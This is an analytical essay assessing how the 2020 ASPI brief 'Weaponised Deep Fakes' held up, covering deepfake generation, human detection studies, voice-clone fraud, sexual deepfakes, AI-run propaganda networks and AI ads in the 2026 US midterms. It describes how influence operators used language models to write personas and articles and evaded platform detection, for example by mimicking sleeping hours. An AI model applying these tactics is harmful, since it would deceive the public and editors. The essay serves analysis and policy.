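# ASPI's 2020 Brief "Weaponised Deep Fakes" and How Its Projections Held Up

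## The brief and its forecast of the technology

A deepfake is a video, image, sound recording or text forged with deep learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a network of simple computing units learns a task from many examples. Some of the first public cases date from November 2017, when Reddit users put celebrities' faces onto pornographic videos. In April 2020 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that has supplied the Australian government with ideas on defence and strategy since 2001, published the policy brief *Weaponised deep fakes*, by Hannah Smith and Katherine Mansted. Smith was a researcher at ASPI's International Cyber Policy Centre, and Mansted was senior adviser for public policy at the Australian National University's National Security College, which supported the work. They wrote for policymakers, who in their view had a "narrowing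 window of opportunity" to act.

"Weaponised Deep Fakes" does not present the technology as harmful in itself. Deep learning can forge a face, but it can also help design drugs or catch poachers, and the popular face-swapping apps were toys. The brief warns that once realistic forgeries cost very little, criminals, activists and small groups can run the kind of information campaign that used to take a state's resources. It expects deepfakes to do little damage on their own and to be dangerous when combined with an attack that already works, such as phishing, or a trend already under way, such as falling trust in democratic institutions.

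Smith and Mansted expected four existing harms to grow: cyber-enabled crime, propaganda, military deception in a crisis, and distrust of institutions. They proposed three remedies: software that detects fakes, changes in how people and platforms behave online, and standards for files to carry proof of their authenticity. They gave no dates or probabilities, which makes the accuracy of their forecast hard to assess.

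### Why a crude forgery can be enough

Smith and Mansted argued that deep learning mainly helps propagandists by automating their work. It lets a person with little skill produce passable material quickly, and they thought this saving in labour mattered more than any gain in realism. In their view, a fake comment under a news article only has to be "good enough", because people skimming the comments forgive clumsy writing and don't take the time to look for corroboration, as experts do. They therefore thought the public's tendency to worry about flawless forgeries that fool experts was mostly misplaced.

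The brief's best evidence came from cheap fakes, which people make without AI by slowing, cutting or relabelling a real recording. In May 2019 a video spread in which Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, appeared to slur her words. Someone had slowed a real recording to 75% speed and corrected the pitch. In November 2018 the conspiracy website InfoWars published an edited clip in which the CNN journalist Jim Acosta seemed to behave aggressively towards staff, and the White House press secretary's official account tweeted it to justify taking away his press pass. Experts quickly identified both videos as false, but both still had a political effect. The technique is also older than the internet. Before the British election of 1983, members of the punk band Crass spliced speeches by Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan into a fake telephone call full of belligerent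 remarks.

These cases show that a crude forgery can be useful, but they don't show how many viewers changed their minds. They also leave open why anyone would bother with deep learning if slowing a tape is enough.

*Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025) reports an experiment that bears on both points. In spring 2023, 802 Austrians each saw one of four Facebook posts about Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. One had a genuine interview clip, and another had the same clip with a false caption. The third had a cheap fake, with audio from other interviews cut in. The fourth had a deepfake, for which a voice imitator recorded new words and an app redrew the lips. All three false versions claimed that she favours Christian refugees. Viewers found the deepfake the least credible, rating it 2.37 on a seven-point scale, against 3.28 for the cheap fake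 and 3.78 for the genuine clip. Yet people who saw the deepfake (4.01) or the cheap fake (4.25) believed the false claim more than those who saw the genuine clip (3.47).

People distrusted the video but still absorbed some of its message, which is close to what the "good enough" idea predicts. However, the effects were small, and three other false beliefs that the researchers measured did not change. The deepfake was no better than the cheap fake at getting people to believe the claim. It lowered opinions of von der Leyen compared with the genuine clip, while the cheap fake's smaller effect was not statistically significant.

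Earlier American research supports the same conclusion. *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports experiments with 5,724 people in autumn 2020. In one, participants scrolled through a mock newsfeed where some saw an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren as a deepfake video, while others got it as audio, text or an impersonator's skit. The video was no more deceptive than other fake news. So if deep learning gives forgers an edge, it probably comes more from cost and volume than from how persuasive each item is, and the brief's argument depends mainly on its forecast about cost.

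### Seven tools, and the engine that changed

Smith and Mansted listed seven tools available in 2020, which forgers often combine. Face swapping puts a target's face on another body. Re-enactment lets a performer control the target's expressions, as researchers did with footage of Vladimir Putin. Lip syncing alters the mouth to match new audio; an art installation used it to show Richard Nixon mourning astronauts who had in fact returned safely from the Moon. Motion transfer copies one person's body movements onto another. Image generation produces faces, objects or rooms that never existed, audio generation clones a voice from a small sample, and text generation writes anything from a one-line comment to a news article. The list does not include generating a whole video from a written description, now one of the technology's most striking capabilities.

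"Weaponised Deep Fakes" gave the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other, as an example of what was cutting the time and labour needed to make fakes. The first network, the generator, turns random numbers into a picture, such as a face. The second, the discriminator, receives a mixture of these fakes and real pictures and gives each a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the picture is real. Training adjusts the discriminator so that real pictures score higher and fakes lower, then adjusts the generator so that its next fakes score higher. If D is the discriminator's score, G the generator, x a real picture and z the random numbers, the discriminator's training raises the average of log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z))) and the generator's training lowers it. Ideally, after thousands or millions of rounds, the discriminator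 scores every picture 1/2 because it can no longer tell fakes from real pictures, though a person still might.

Developers later moved from GANs to diffusion models for generating images and video. To train a diffusion model, they add varying amounts of random noise to real pictures and have a network learn to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided at each step by a written prompt. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) traces the change in video. In 2022 Google's Imagen Video produced high-definition clips from text. Later systems added transformers, the network design behind today's chatbots, to keep distant frames consistent, and Google's Veo 3 added ambient sound and lip-synced dialogue. Text generators use large language models (LLMs), networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text and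 can therefore write one.

This hardly damages the forecast. Smith and Mansted offered GANs as an example, and also pointed to growing computing power.

### What a member of the public can make in 2026

Soon after publication, *Deep fakes will exacerbate challenges Australia already faces in the digital age*, an article on ASPI's commentary site The Strategist, repeated the forecast without qualification, predicting that the technology "will only become better and more accessible". The forecast could have failed if good generators had stayed in laboratories or become too expensive for amateurs, or if vendors had restricted them until an ordinary customer could make nothing deceptive. The starting point was also modest, since fakes within a layman's reach were often recognisable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Australian Group Chronicles the Growing Realism of ‘Deep Fakes’* (2020), a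 news report on the brief.

Deseret News (2024) reported that by October 2024 a student at Utah Valley University could make a deepfake alone in a weekend, using a free online generator and two real videos, one of herself and one of a teammate. Two years later, less source material was needed. ElevenLabs' *Creatify Aurora 2.0*, a commercial product, turns one photograph and one audio clip into a talking figure that blinks and gestures, for up to 59 seconds in high definition. Dellinger (2026), in *Grimes Shows Off Her Acting Chops in New AI Movie*, described a largely AI-generated feature film by a YouTuber, due in cinemas. Access has also spread covertly. Priyadarshini (2026), in *A hidden network of nudifying tools*, reported that investigators had found hundreds of apps that posed as pet-photo editors or language tutors but ran explicit AI generators.

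Smith and Mansted were clearly right about access, though some obstacles remain. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) built a test set of fake videos of people speaking in public. In March 2026 they paid for access to one website, Higgsfield, and used four leading commercial generators through it. They skipped podium and press-room scenes because of the platform's restrictions, but the providers refused only six of their other requests. They also ran three free, downloadable models, which needed between 3 and 33 minutes to make a single video on a data-centre chip that few households own. An amateur in 2026 therefore mostly relies on paid online services, which restrict some content.

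### Whether viewers can tell

*Weaponised Deep Fakes* also states that people often can't easily spot a deepfake. If this still holds in 2026, viewers should do little better than chance when judging clips from current generators. Several teams have tested this with a mix of real and fake silent clips. Sarfraz and colleagues showed 36 clips of films, historical scenes and landscapes to 87 people without professional experience of AI or video. Shykula and colleagues tested an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had 20 reviewers judge scenes of war, disaster and emergency, and allowed "uncertain" as an answer.

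| Study | Fakes called fake | Real clips called real | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 57% | 64% | about 60% |
| Shykula and colleagues | 52.6% | 76.0% | 64% |
| Liang and colleagues | 60.3% | 71.9% | 66% |

Random guessing would give 50% in the last column. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, got a similar overall figure, 62.5%, from 973 American adults who watched everyday scenes. On average, these adults guessed their own score almost exactly but wrongly expected others to do worse. Viewers can therefore still tell fakes from real clips to some extent, and the subtitle of *DF26*, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", goes too far. The viewers who caught 52.6% of fakes called only 24% of real clips fake, so they were still about twice as likely to suspect a fake as a real clip.

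The averages overstate how well viewers would detect a forger's work, because a forger can choose the best generator. Liang and colleagues found that reviewers recognised only 40.7% of clips from Seedance 2.0 as fake. In the tests by Shykula and colleagues, people caught just 25.2% of the clips that one free model, LTX 2.3, had animated from a real opening frame. They wrongly labelled real footage as fake at almost the same rate, so they could not tell the two apart. The same volunteers caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two collections built around older methods such as face swapping and lip syncing, which is the clearest sign that the technology has advanced.

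In *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, a Utah Valley University study, Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026) asked 632 Americans how they would vote on an invented housing measure, showed each of them one real or synthetic video for or against it, and asked again. They then told participants that the video might be a deepfake. Of those who had seen a deepfake, 16.4% identified it as one, 58.7% thought it was real, and the rest were unsure. Students had made the deepfakes with public tools on "an old, student-owned laptop", Brandon Amacher told FOX 13. KSL also covered the study in *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026).

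The 16.4% is not comparable with the table because these viewers watched without warning and could answer "unsure". Across both kinds of video, 19.3% of guesses were "deepfake", so people who watched a real video must have given that answer more often than people who watched a fake one. Viewers seem to have had no ability to tell the two apart. The evidence for the claim in KSL's headline is weaker. Amacher and colleagues recorded only the size of each change of opinion and ignored its direction, so a voter the video repelled counts the same as one it won over. They also had no comparison group that watched nothing, and failing to find a difference between real and fake videos doesn't prove that the two persuade equally well.

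Still pictures are the main exception. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested 1,664 people on portraits from two of the leading generators of July 2025, and the average score was 85.2%. Accuracy fell with age, by about 0.6 percentage points a year among people using phones. People were more often right when they relied on skin texture, a painted look or intuition. Observers had often failed to detect GAN faces a few years earlier, so newer generators are not always harder to detect, though a vendor could remove the painted look in its next release. People may also do better in groups, as suggested by the title of *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026), a paper about a Reddit forum for identifying such media. Almost all the experiments test people alone.

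How well cloned voices fool listeners depends on the clone. In one study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. But the 1,290 listeners in *VIPBench* (2026) judged a clone and a real recording of the same speaker to be two different people in 41% of responses. Text may be the easiest medium to fake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites another study in which participants, after a five-minute conversation, mistook text from OpenAI's GPT-4o for a human's 77% of the time.

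### The foreword

The brief's foreword is an example of machine-generated text. It opens with "Fakes are all around us", includes the claim that, according to academic analysis, 1 in 5 photos is fraudulent, and is signed "GPT-2 deep learning algorithm". A portrait of a smiling woman appears beside it. Smith and Mansted produced the text by pasting an opening sentence about deepfakes into a free website that ran GPT-2, an early LLM from OpenAI, and took the portrait from a site that generates faces. This took about five minutes, and they explained it directly below the text and in a note. They cited no analysis for the 1-in-5 figure, which GPT-2 generated as a plausible continuation of their sentence.

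On 1 May 2020 ASPI released a podcast episode about *Weaponised deep fakes* (2020). The episode's SoundCloud listing begins by quoting the foreword's first two sentences, including the statistic. It then names the presenter and the two authors but does not say that a machine wrote the quoted text, so a reader would naturally take the figure for one of Smith and Mansted's findings. The podcast directory Metacast repeats the quotation in its copy of ASPI's description.

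Carelessness is a more likely explanation than deceit. ASPI's other page for the episode, The Strategist's *Policy, Guns and Money* (2020), does not include such a quotation, and The Strategist's *ASPI's decades* (2021) reprints the whole foreword and credits GPT-2. By coincidence, later research that Weikmann and colleagues cite did find misinformation in 20% of a set of images. But those were Facebook images about American politics, and the count included memes and genuine photographs with misleading captions.

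## Fraud and automated propaganda

Smith and Mansted expected both fraud and propaganda to grow because deep learning lets people make more forgeries with less work. Their projection about fraud would be right if criminals regularly used cloned voices and faces to take money that an ordinary email would not have got them. Propaganda needs separate tests for how much is produced and how many people read it, because a machine may write thousands of comments a day that nobody reads.

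### Cloned voices and faces

The brief's main example of fraud dates from March 2019, when the chief executive of a British energy company transferred €220,000 on the orders of a caller who sounded like his boss, the head of the German parent company. According to the Wall Street Journal article that Smith and Mansted cited, the caller told him to pay a Hungarian supplier within the hour. The caller rang back to claim that the parent company had reimbursed the money, then rang a third time to ask for another payment. By then the executive had noticed that no reimbursement had arrived and that the call came from an Austrian number, and he didn't pay again. The first payment had already gone from Hungary to Mexico.

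Voice-cloning software extracts a voice's characteristics, such as pitch and timbre, from a recording and uses them to read typed text aloud in that voice or to convert a caller's speech into it. As in any payment fraud, the criminals also have to find out who can authorise a transfer, invent an urgent reason for it and move the money before the victim checks.

Smith and Mansted stated as fact that AI was used in this case, but the public evidence is thin and comes from the company's insurer, Euler Hermes. The victim had recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice, and the insurer's fraud specialist inferred that the criminals had used cloning software. The specialist also cloned his own voice with a commercial program and found the result realistic. This shows only that such a fraud was possible, and a good impressionist could have made the same calls.

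The evidence is better for a much larger fraud in early 2024. An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a confidential transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer, and suspected phishing. The employee then joined a video call with what appeared to be the financial officer and several colleagues, and made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million). Hong Kong police concluded that everyone else on the call was fake. They believed that the fraudsters had prepared the videos in advance from public footage, and that the figures on screen gave orders but hardly conversed. Arup later confirmed that the criminals had used fake voices and images. This closely matches the brief's prediction, since the deepfake made a failing phishing attempt succeed.

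Much of the AI use in everyday fraud is less spectacular. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that used AI to make its existing routines faster and less prone to error. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who had ChatGPT write messages that might be more engaging and sound less foreign. OpenAI mostly sees what people do with its own products, so its cases probably overstate the share of fraud that relies on text.

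Official totals don't show how much deepfakes have added to fraud losses. For 2024 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded losses of $16.6 billion, including about $2.8 billion from business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier. It gave no separate figure for cloned voices or faces. In Australia, the National Anti-Scam Centre reported that losses fell from A$2.7 billion in 2023 to A$2.0 billion in 2024, even as deepfake tools improved. Deepfakes can make an individual fraud succeed, but national losses also depend on what banks, telephone companies and police do.

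### A fake explosion and the stock market

Smith and Mansted also expected criminals to use deepfakes for economic sabotage. They cited a 2013 incident in which the Syrian Electronic Army hijacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and claimed that an explosion had injured President Obama. American share prices fell by roughly 1% and recovered within minutes. Smith and Mansted asked readers to imagine the same claim accompanied by a deepfake video of the explosion.

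A similar case occurred on 22 May 2023, when Twitter accounts spread an apparently AI-generated picture of black smoke beside the Pentagon. One of the accounts had a paid blue tick and a name that suggested a link to Bloomberg News. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 0.3%, then recovered after the local fire department denied the story. Viewers had also noticed that a fence in the picture blended into the barriers in front of it.

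The 2013 message, sent from a stolen but trusted account, moved the market about three times as far as the Pentagon picture, which impostors posted. The comparison is loose because an injured president is worse news than smoke near a building. It still suggests that the market reacted in 2013 mainly because the account was trusted, and that an image adds little when no reputable source vouches for it. The brief's scenario combined a trusted account with a convincing video, so the Pentagon picture only partly tests it. Nobody has shown that the picture's maker was trying to profit from it.

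### Sexual deepfakes

The brief discusses sexual deepfakes as a threat in only one sentence, in its section on cybercrime. In that sentence, Smith and Mansted cite a BBC News story from February 2018 for the estimate that 90% of existing deepfakes were pornographic. The story appeared about three months after the first Reddit fakes and could not show what existed in April 2020. A better source was available from 2019, when the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as non-consensual pornography.

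The 90% figure was therefore about right for video, though Deeptrace could count only the fakes it recognised. The figure is doubtful if it also includes text and still images, because free websites were already producing both on demand.

The harm soon spread beyond celebrities. In September 2023 more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo learned that boys were circulating fake nude pictures of them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated that Grok, the chatbot built into X (formerly Twitter), had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and used a broad definition of "sexualised", but even a small fraction of that total would mean many victims.

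Smith and Mansted correctly observed that sexual deepfakes were increasing but gave them too little space, perhaps because they treated deepfakes mainly as a means of deceiving an audience. A fake nude can humiliate its subject even if every viewer knows it is fake.

### Taking people "out of the loop"

In 2020 people still wrote most online propaganda. Some of them worked for Russian "troll farms", businesses whose employees pose as ordinary members of the public. Smith and Mansted thought that text generators could help take humans "out of the loop". They cited a design for a program that would pick out the main points of a news article and write comments likely to attract attention. They also reproduced a computer-generated comment about a change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. Every participant in a 2019 study had thought a human wrote it.

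"Weaponised Deep Fakes" notes that workers at the Internet Research Agency, a troll farm in St Petersburg, allegedly had to post 135 comments of at least 200 characters in a 12-hour shift, which comes to at least 27,000 characters. LLM vendors charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about four characters in English, so this minimum is about 6,750 tokens. At the $10 per million output tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-5 when it released the model in August 2025, generating that much text would cost just under 7 cents.

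Input tokens add to the cost. If each comment requires 1,000 tokens of instructions and context, including the post being replied to, input adds 17 cents to one troll's daily quota at GPT-5's launch price of $1.25 per million input tokens. The quotas of a thousand trolls would then cost about $7,100 for a 30-day month.

Smith and Mansted put the agency's budget for interfering in American politics at about $1.25 million a month. That is somewhat misleading, because the US indictment behind the figure describes a project that also targeted Russians and other foreign audiences. The money also had to cover much more than writing comments, which a model can now do for very little.

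Propagandists who use AI still need accounts that platforms won't delete and a way to get strangers to look at them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a Chinese operation whose internal work reports dealt at length with these problems. The operators planned to build up personas with posts about daily life, keep backup accounts and separate the accounts' activity so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. They also considered buying advertisements. Another operation used an X account with 17,000 followers that had been silent for most of a decade. OpenAI thought someone had probably hijacked and repurposed the account, so its follower count may be a poor measure of its audience.

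The closest match to the brief's projection is a network that CyberCX, an Australian security company, exposed in August 2024. Mansted, who co-wrote the brief, was leading the company's cyber intelligence work at the time, so she was also responsible for some of the best evidence for her own projection. CyberCX identified at least 5,000 inauthentic accounts on X and judged that a system built around an LLM almost certainly controlled them (*Green Cicada Network*, 2024). The system reworded divisive posts by real people as new posts and replies, and had its accounts engage with the originals. It concentrated on American politics but also picked up disputes in Australia, Britain, India and elsewhere. CyberCX linked the system to China and thought that one person might have developed it and that it might run on high-end consumer hardware.

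That is roughly what "out of the loop" would look like. However, most of the accounts were dormant and some of the output was malformed. CyberCX judged the network unlikely to have much political influence as it stood, but its analysts warned that the operators might be preparing for the American presidential election that November.

The network, or a very similar one, came back. In *A New Brood*, a report from Clemson University, Murray, Linvill and Warren (2026) described AI-assisted accounts on X that posed as Australians, Americans and Filipinos and commented on each country's politics and culture. They thought the network very likely originated in China. Murray told the Australian news site Crikey that it was "an AI-powered troll farm". X suspended the accounts after Crikey's inquiries, according to the newsletter article *X’s pro-China takedown highlights a bigger transparency gap*,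 but only 27 of them posed as Australians. The Clemson report matters partly because the researchers had no stake in the 2020 forecast.

In other operations, people still do much of the work. OpenAI thought a social media team at a private Chinese technology company, working for provincial governments, probably ran the operation with the detailed work reports. In October 2026 it described a Russian group that had set up a think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, to damage Ukraine's reputation. Although the group had access to ChatGPT, local employees who apparently did not know whom they were working for produced most of the think tank's original content, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

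OpenAI's cases are biased towards human involvement because its investigators mostly find people typing requests into ChatGPT. The company can't inspect what operators do with downloaded models, which it says Chinese operations increasingly plan to use. The evidence supports a modest version of ASPI's projection. AI now does much of the writing, and a few operations have automated much more.

### From "Katie Jones" to invented journalists

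Smith and Mansted also expected generated faces and text to make fake accounts more believable. Their example was "Katie Jones", a LinkedIn profile that journalists discovered in 2019. Intelligence operatives allegedly created it, probably to gather information about people who work in security. The profile had a generated portrait and listed a job at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Researchers found flaws in the photograph and asked the think tank whether it employed such a person.

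Seven years later, an Iranian operation was running far more elaborate personas. OpenAI named it "Bogus Bylines" in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026). The operators invented seven journalists, most of them supposedly American freelancers, and placed almost 100 articles under those names. According to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026), they gave ChatGPT English drafts with instructions in Persian. The model assessed a draft against a publication's submission guidelines and suggested changes. Once the operators had approved these, it wrote the covering email to the editor.

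An editor who looked up one of these writers might find a biography, earlier articles and accounts on several social networks. The writers claimed to be freelancers, so there was no employer to ask. In *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, Mina (2026) traced how a column by "Ervin B. Hoskins" reached the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida, through an organisation called PeaceVoice. PeaceVoice had supplied the paper with articles for years, so the publisher did not check who the author was, and PeaceVoice did not know either. The articles did not have to be false or extreme. One by Hoskins criticised an Israeli minister while supporting Israel's security.

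Instagram's public transparency information showed that Hoskins's account was based in Iran. Even so, the comparison with Katie Jones shows what easily generated text changed. A generated portrait could make a profile look real briefly, but a model that writes competent articles can also give the invented person a record of published work.

Operators can impersonate real people in a similar way. Mina also describes an investigation by the AI company Anthropic into an operator who gave the company's model Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate him. The operator used the results in conversations with people who did not know they were talking to an imitation.

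### How far the operations spread

Cheap output is not the same as influence, and outsiders can rarely measure influence directly. Many researchers therefore use the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI, proposed in 2020 in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*. It has six categories:

- Category One: the operation stays within one community on one platform.
- Category Two: it reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform.
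- Category Three: it reaches several communities on several platforms.
- Category Four: other media, such as newspapers, pick it up.
- Category Five: celebrities or politicians amplify it.
- Category Six: it provokes a policy response or a call to violence.

The scale measures how far material spreads, not whether anyone believes it. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 critique, argues that the scale suits operations that need to go viral better than it suits others. A spy who uses a fake profile to befriend five officials would get a low rating but might still do serious damage.

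Most AI-assisted operations receive low ratings. In June 2026 OpenAI put a Chinese campaign about American technology policy and tariffs in Category One. The same report gave no rating to the campaign about data centres, but neither campaign appeared to have gained much authentic engagement. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) examined a Chinese operation that produced bulk comments about the South China Sea and Hong Kong. It put the operation in Category Two and found that the only replies and reposts often came from the operation's own accounts. One operator posted criticism of Hong Kong activists from one account and praise for them from another. The report concluded that AI had made the work more convenient without necessarily making the operators more capable.

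Bogus Bylines allows a useful comparison because the same people used both mass comments and planted articles. OpenAI rated the comments Category Two and the articles Category Four, as Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports. The comments usually got a few likes, many from the operation's own accounts. In their internal reports, the operators counted the views of the posts they had commented under, which made the results look far better than they were. The articles reached the audiences of real publications. Middle East Monitor, which has nearly two million Facebook followers, ran at least 21 of them, according to i24NEWS. We can't tell from the follower count how many people read the articles or changed their minds because of them.

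A Russian operation had some success with video. It reached Category Three in 2024, mainly because real organisations had dealt with its websites as "information partners" (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI (2025) also examined the operation's videos, which were presented by an AI newsreader. The most popular had 63,300 views, but OpenAI found no sign that the videos on the operation's YouTube channel had spread further.

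Two Six Technologies, an American contractor, studied pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026 and found much the same pattern. The typical account received one like, share or other engagement for every 3 to 50 posts. In each year, though, about 15 pro-Russian accounts had tens of thousands of followers and averaged 17 to 22 engagements a post, many of them from real people. By 2026 most of these accounts' posts were original. The study covers only the fake accounts that the contractor's software recognised, so it is most likely to have missed the most convincing ones.

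Russian and Chinese operators both halved their number of posts while improving the quality, according to Cyber Security News, and some accounts imitated sleeping hours to avoid detection. This doesn't fit well with the brief's emphasis on volume. Smith and Mansted thought deepfakes would be especially useful for Russian-style propaganda, which tries to overwhelm people with quantity. But once everybody can produce unlimited text, more of it is probably worth little, and it makes a network easier to spot.

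### Groups outside the state

The brief predicted that lower costs would bring more non-state groups into propaganda, with extremists a particular concern. In May 2024 the Washington Post reported that Islamic State supporters had been making regular video bulletins with AI newsreaders since March. This shows that some extremists took up the tools, but Islamic State was running skilled media campaigns long before it had AI, so the example is weak evidence that cheap tools brought in new groups.

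Private companies are a more ambiguous case. OpenAI could not say who was behind Bogus Bylines, though the methods resembled those of firms that run opinion campaigns for money. The Chinese company in the June 2026 report was private, but its clients were governments. Cheap text may be making it easier to outsource such campaigns without helping people who previously had no way to reach an audience.

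The clearest example of domestic use comes from American lobbying over AI. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, began investigating a news site called The Wire by Acutus after "Michael Chen", one of its bots, emailed the general counsel of an advocacy group for an interview. Web searches turned up no such reporter at the site. In Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (April 2026), Johnston reported that the site appeared to be funded by a super PAC (a campaign fund that can raise unlimited money) which he associates with OpenAI. According to Tom's Hardware, an automated system drafted and reviewed the site's stories and sent bots to ask real people for quotes. Few known operations have relied less on people. An AI detector classed 69% of the site's 94 articles as entirely machine-generated, although such software makes mistakes.

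## Elections, war and the denial of real recordings

Smith and Mansted thought it unlikely that one flawless deepfake would change an election, a trial or a war, though public worry often centres on that scenario. They reasoned that an informed, expert audience is hard to fool because it is more likely to run detection software, look for corroboration, consider the source and context, and deliberate before acting.

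This works better for judges and generals than for voters, although the brief put elections in the same list. Voters are not experts, and few will run a detector on an attack ad. The brief's "good enough" argument also depends on ordinary people not looking for corroboration. Journalists and rival campaigns can do some of the checking, but that only helps if voters hear about the result and trust whoever did it.

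Smith and Mansted allowed an exception to the main argument for crises, when the stakes are high and time is short. A forger could invent battlefield events or tamper with data to hide real ones from commanders. A fake video of soldiers committing war crimes could provoke violent retaliation. The main argument would be in doubt if a forgery had changed an important decision even though there was time to check it. If the exception matters much, the wars since 2020 should have produced at least one serious deception.

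### Elections up to 2024

According to Smith and Mansted, Belgium's Socialistische Partij Anders was the first political party to use a deepfake to influence public debate. In May 2018 it posted a Facebook video in which Donald Trump appeared to urge Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement. The lip-syncing was imperfect, and the party said it wanted to start a debate, not to fool anyone. The video's only disclaimer was spoken in English and not translated into Dutch. Smith and Mansted knew of no evidence that the video affected the Belgian election.

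By 2024 forgers had better tools. That January a political consultant arranged phone calls to thousands of New Hampshire voters that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the Democratic primary. Biden still won it as a write-in candidate. In December PolitiFact decided that 2024 had not been "the AI election" after all. Tuquero (2026) recalled in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* that most people who spread misinformation had still relied on staged or misrepresented images.

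Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and thought forgers could have made content similar to the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. The exception people cite most often is a fake audio recording from Slovakia's 2023 election, but nobody has shown that it changed the result.

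### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI much more in the 2026 congressional elections. Academics who track political advertising published two counts through the Wesleyan Media Project, the first in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and the second in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) reported their October count. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) gives the October spending figure, quoting the New York Times. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives the final figure, crediting the journalism institute Poynter.

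| Date in 2026 | AI ads found | Spending on them | Share of ads from Republicans and their allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% |
| 4 September | at least 164 | just under $80 million | 80% |
| Mid-October | more than 220 | $137 million | more than 80% |
| After the election | no count given | $187 million | 90% |

Some of the rise after May probably reflects a better search, because the project's own coders had only just started looking for AI in ads. But campaigns were clearly using it more, since 20 of the first 33 ads had appeared since the start of April. The counts leave out subtle uses of AI and include ads that AI merely enhanced. The dollar figures cover showing the ads, not making them, and the later totals may have been calculated differently. Deck put the final sum at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies that campaigns spent only about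 $60,000 in 2024, so the earlier count probably missed a lot.

Democrats held back from using AI partly because their operatives worried about privacy and their own jobs, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst, told Tuquero that Trump's regular use of AI images had made the practice seem normal.

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was one of the main targets. In June a conservative group, Citizens for Sanity, posted six AI ads mocking him. In one he wears a dress and sings a parody of "My Favorite Things" about "changing the gender of all your offspring". Few viewers are likely to have thought the video was real, but the lyrics misstated his position, since he had said that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. Another ad shows him rolling out a welcome mat at the border, though he had called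 for both a welcome mat and a lock on the door. The ads were shown roughly 1.4 million times on Facebook, a count that can include many showings to the same person.

An earlier ad from the National Republican Senatorial Committee is harder to classify because it showed an AI-generated Talarico reading aloud posts that the real Talarico had written. A fact-checker who looked only at the quotations would find nothing wrong.

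Both parties produced such material. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* describes a Kentucky Republican primary ad that showed Representative Thomas Massie checking into a hotel with two left-wing congresswomen. Ads supporting Massie showed his opponent abandoning Trump in a foxhole. In Texas, Democrat Jasmine Crockett used AI to enlarge a crowd.

Candidates also used AI for more routine material. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) ran detection software on websites, X posts and emails from the campaigns of 12,977 American candidates between 2023 and 2025. Detectable AI content, which was often undisclosed, rose significantly, and challengers produced more of it than incumbents. Much of this was probably ordinary campaign writing, and the software makes mistakes.

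### Russian videos

Foreign operations were active too. On 20 October, two weeks before the vote, videos on X baselessly accused Talarico of sexual assault. One showed a supposed former student making a confession to camera. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that one post had more than 1.3 million views and that researchers blamed Storm-1516, a Russian operation with links to military intelligence. Another video, made to look like a newscast, attacked Sherrod Brown, a Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, and used the name and photograph of a real former intern.

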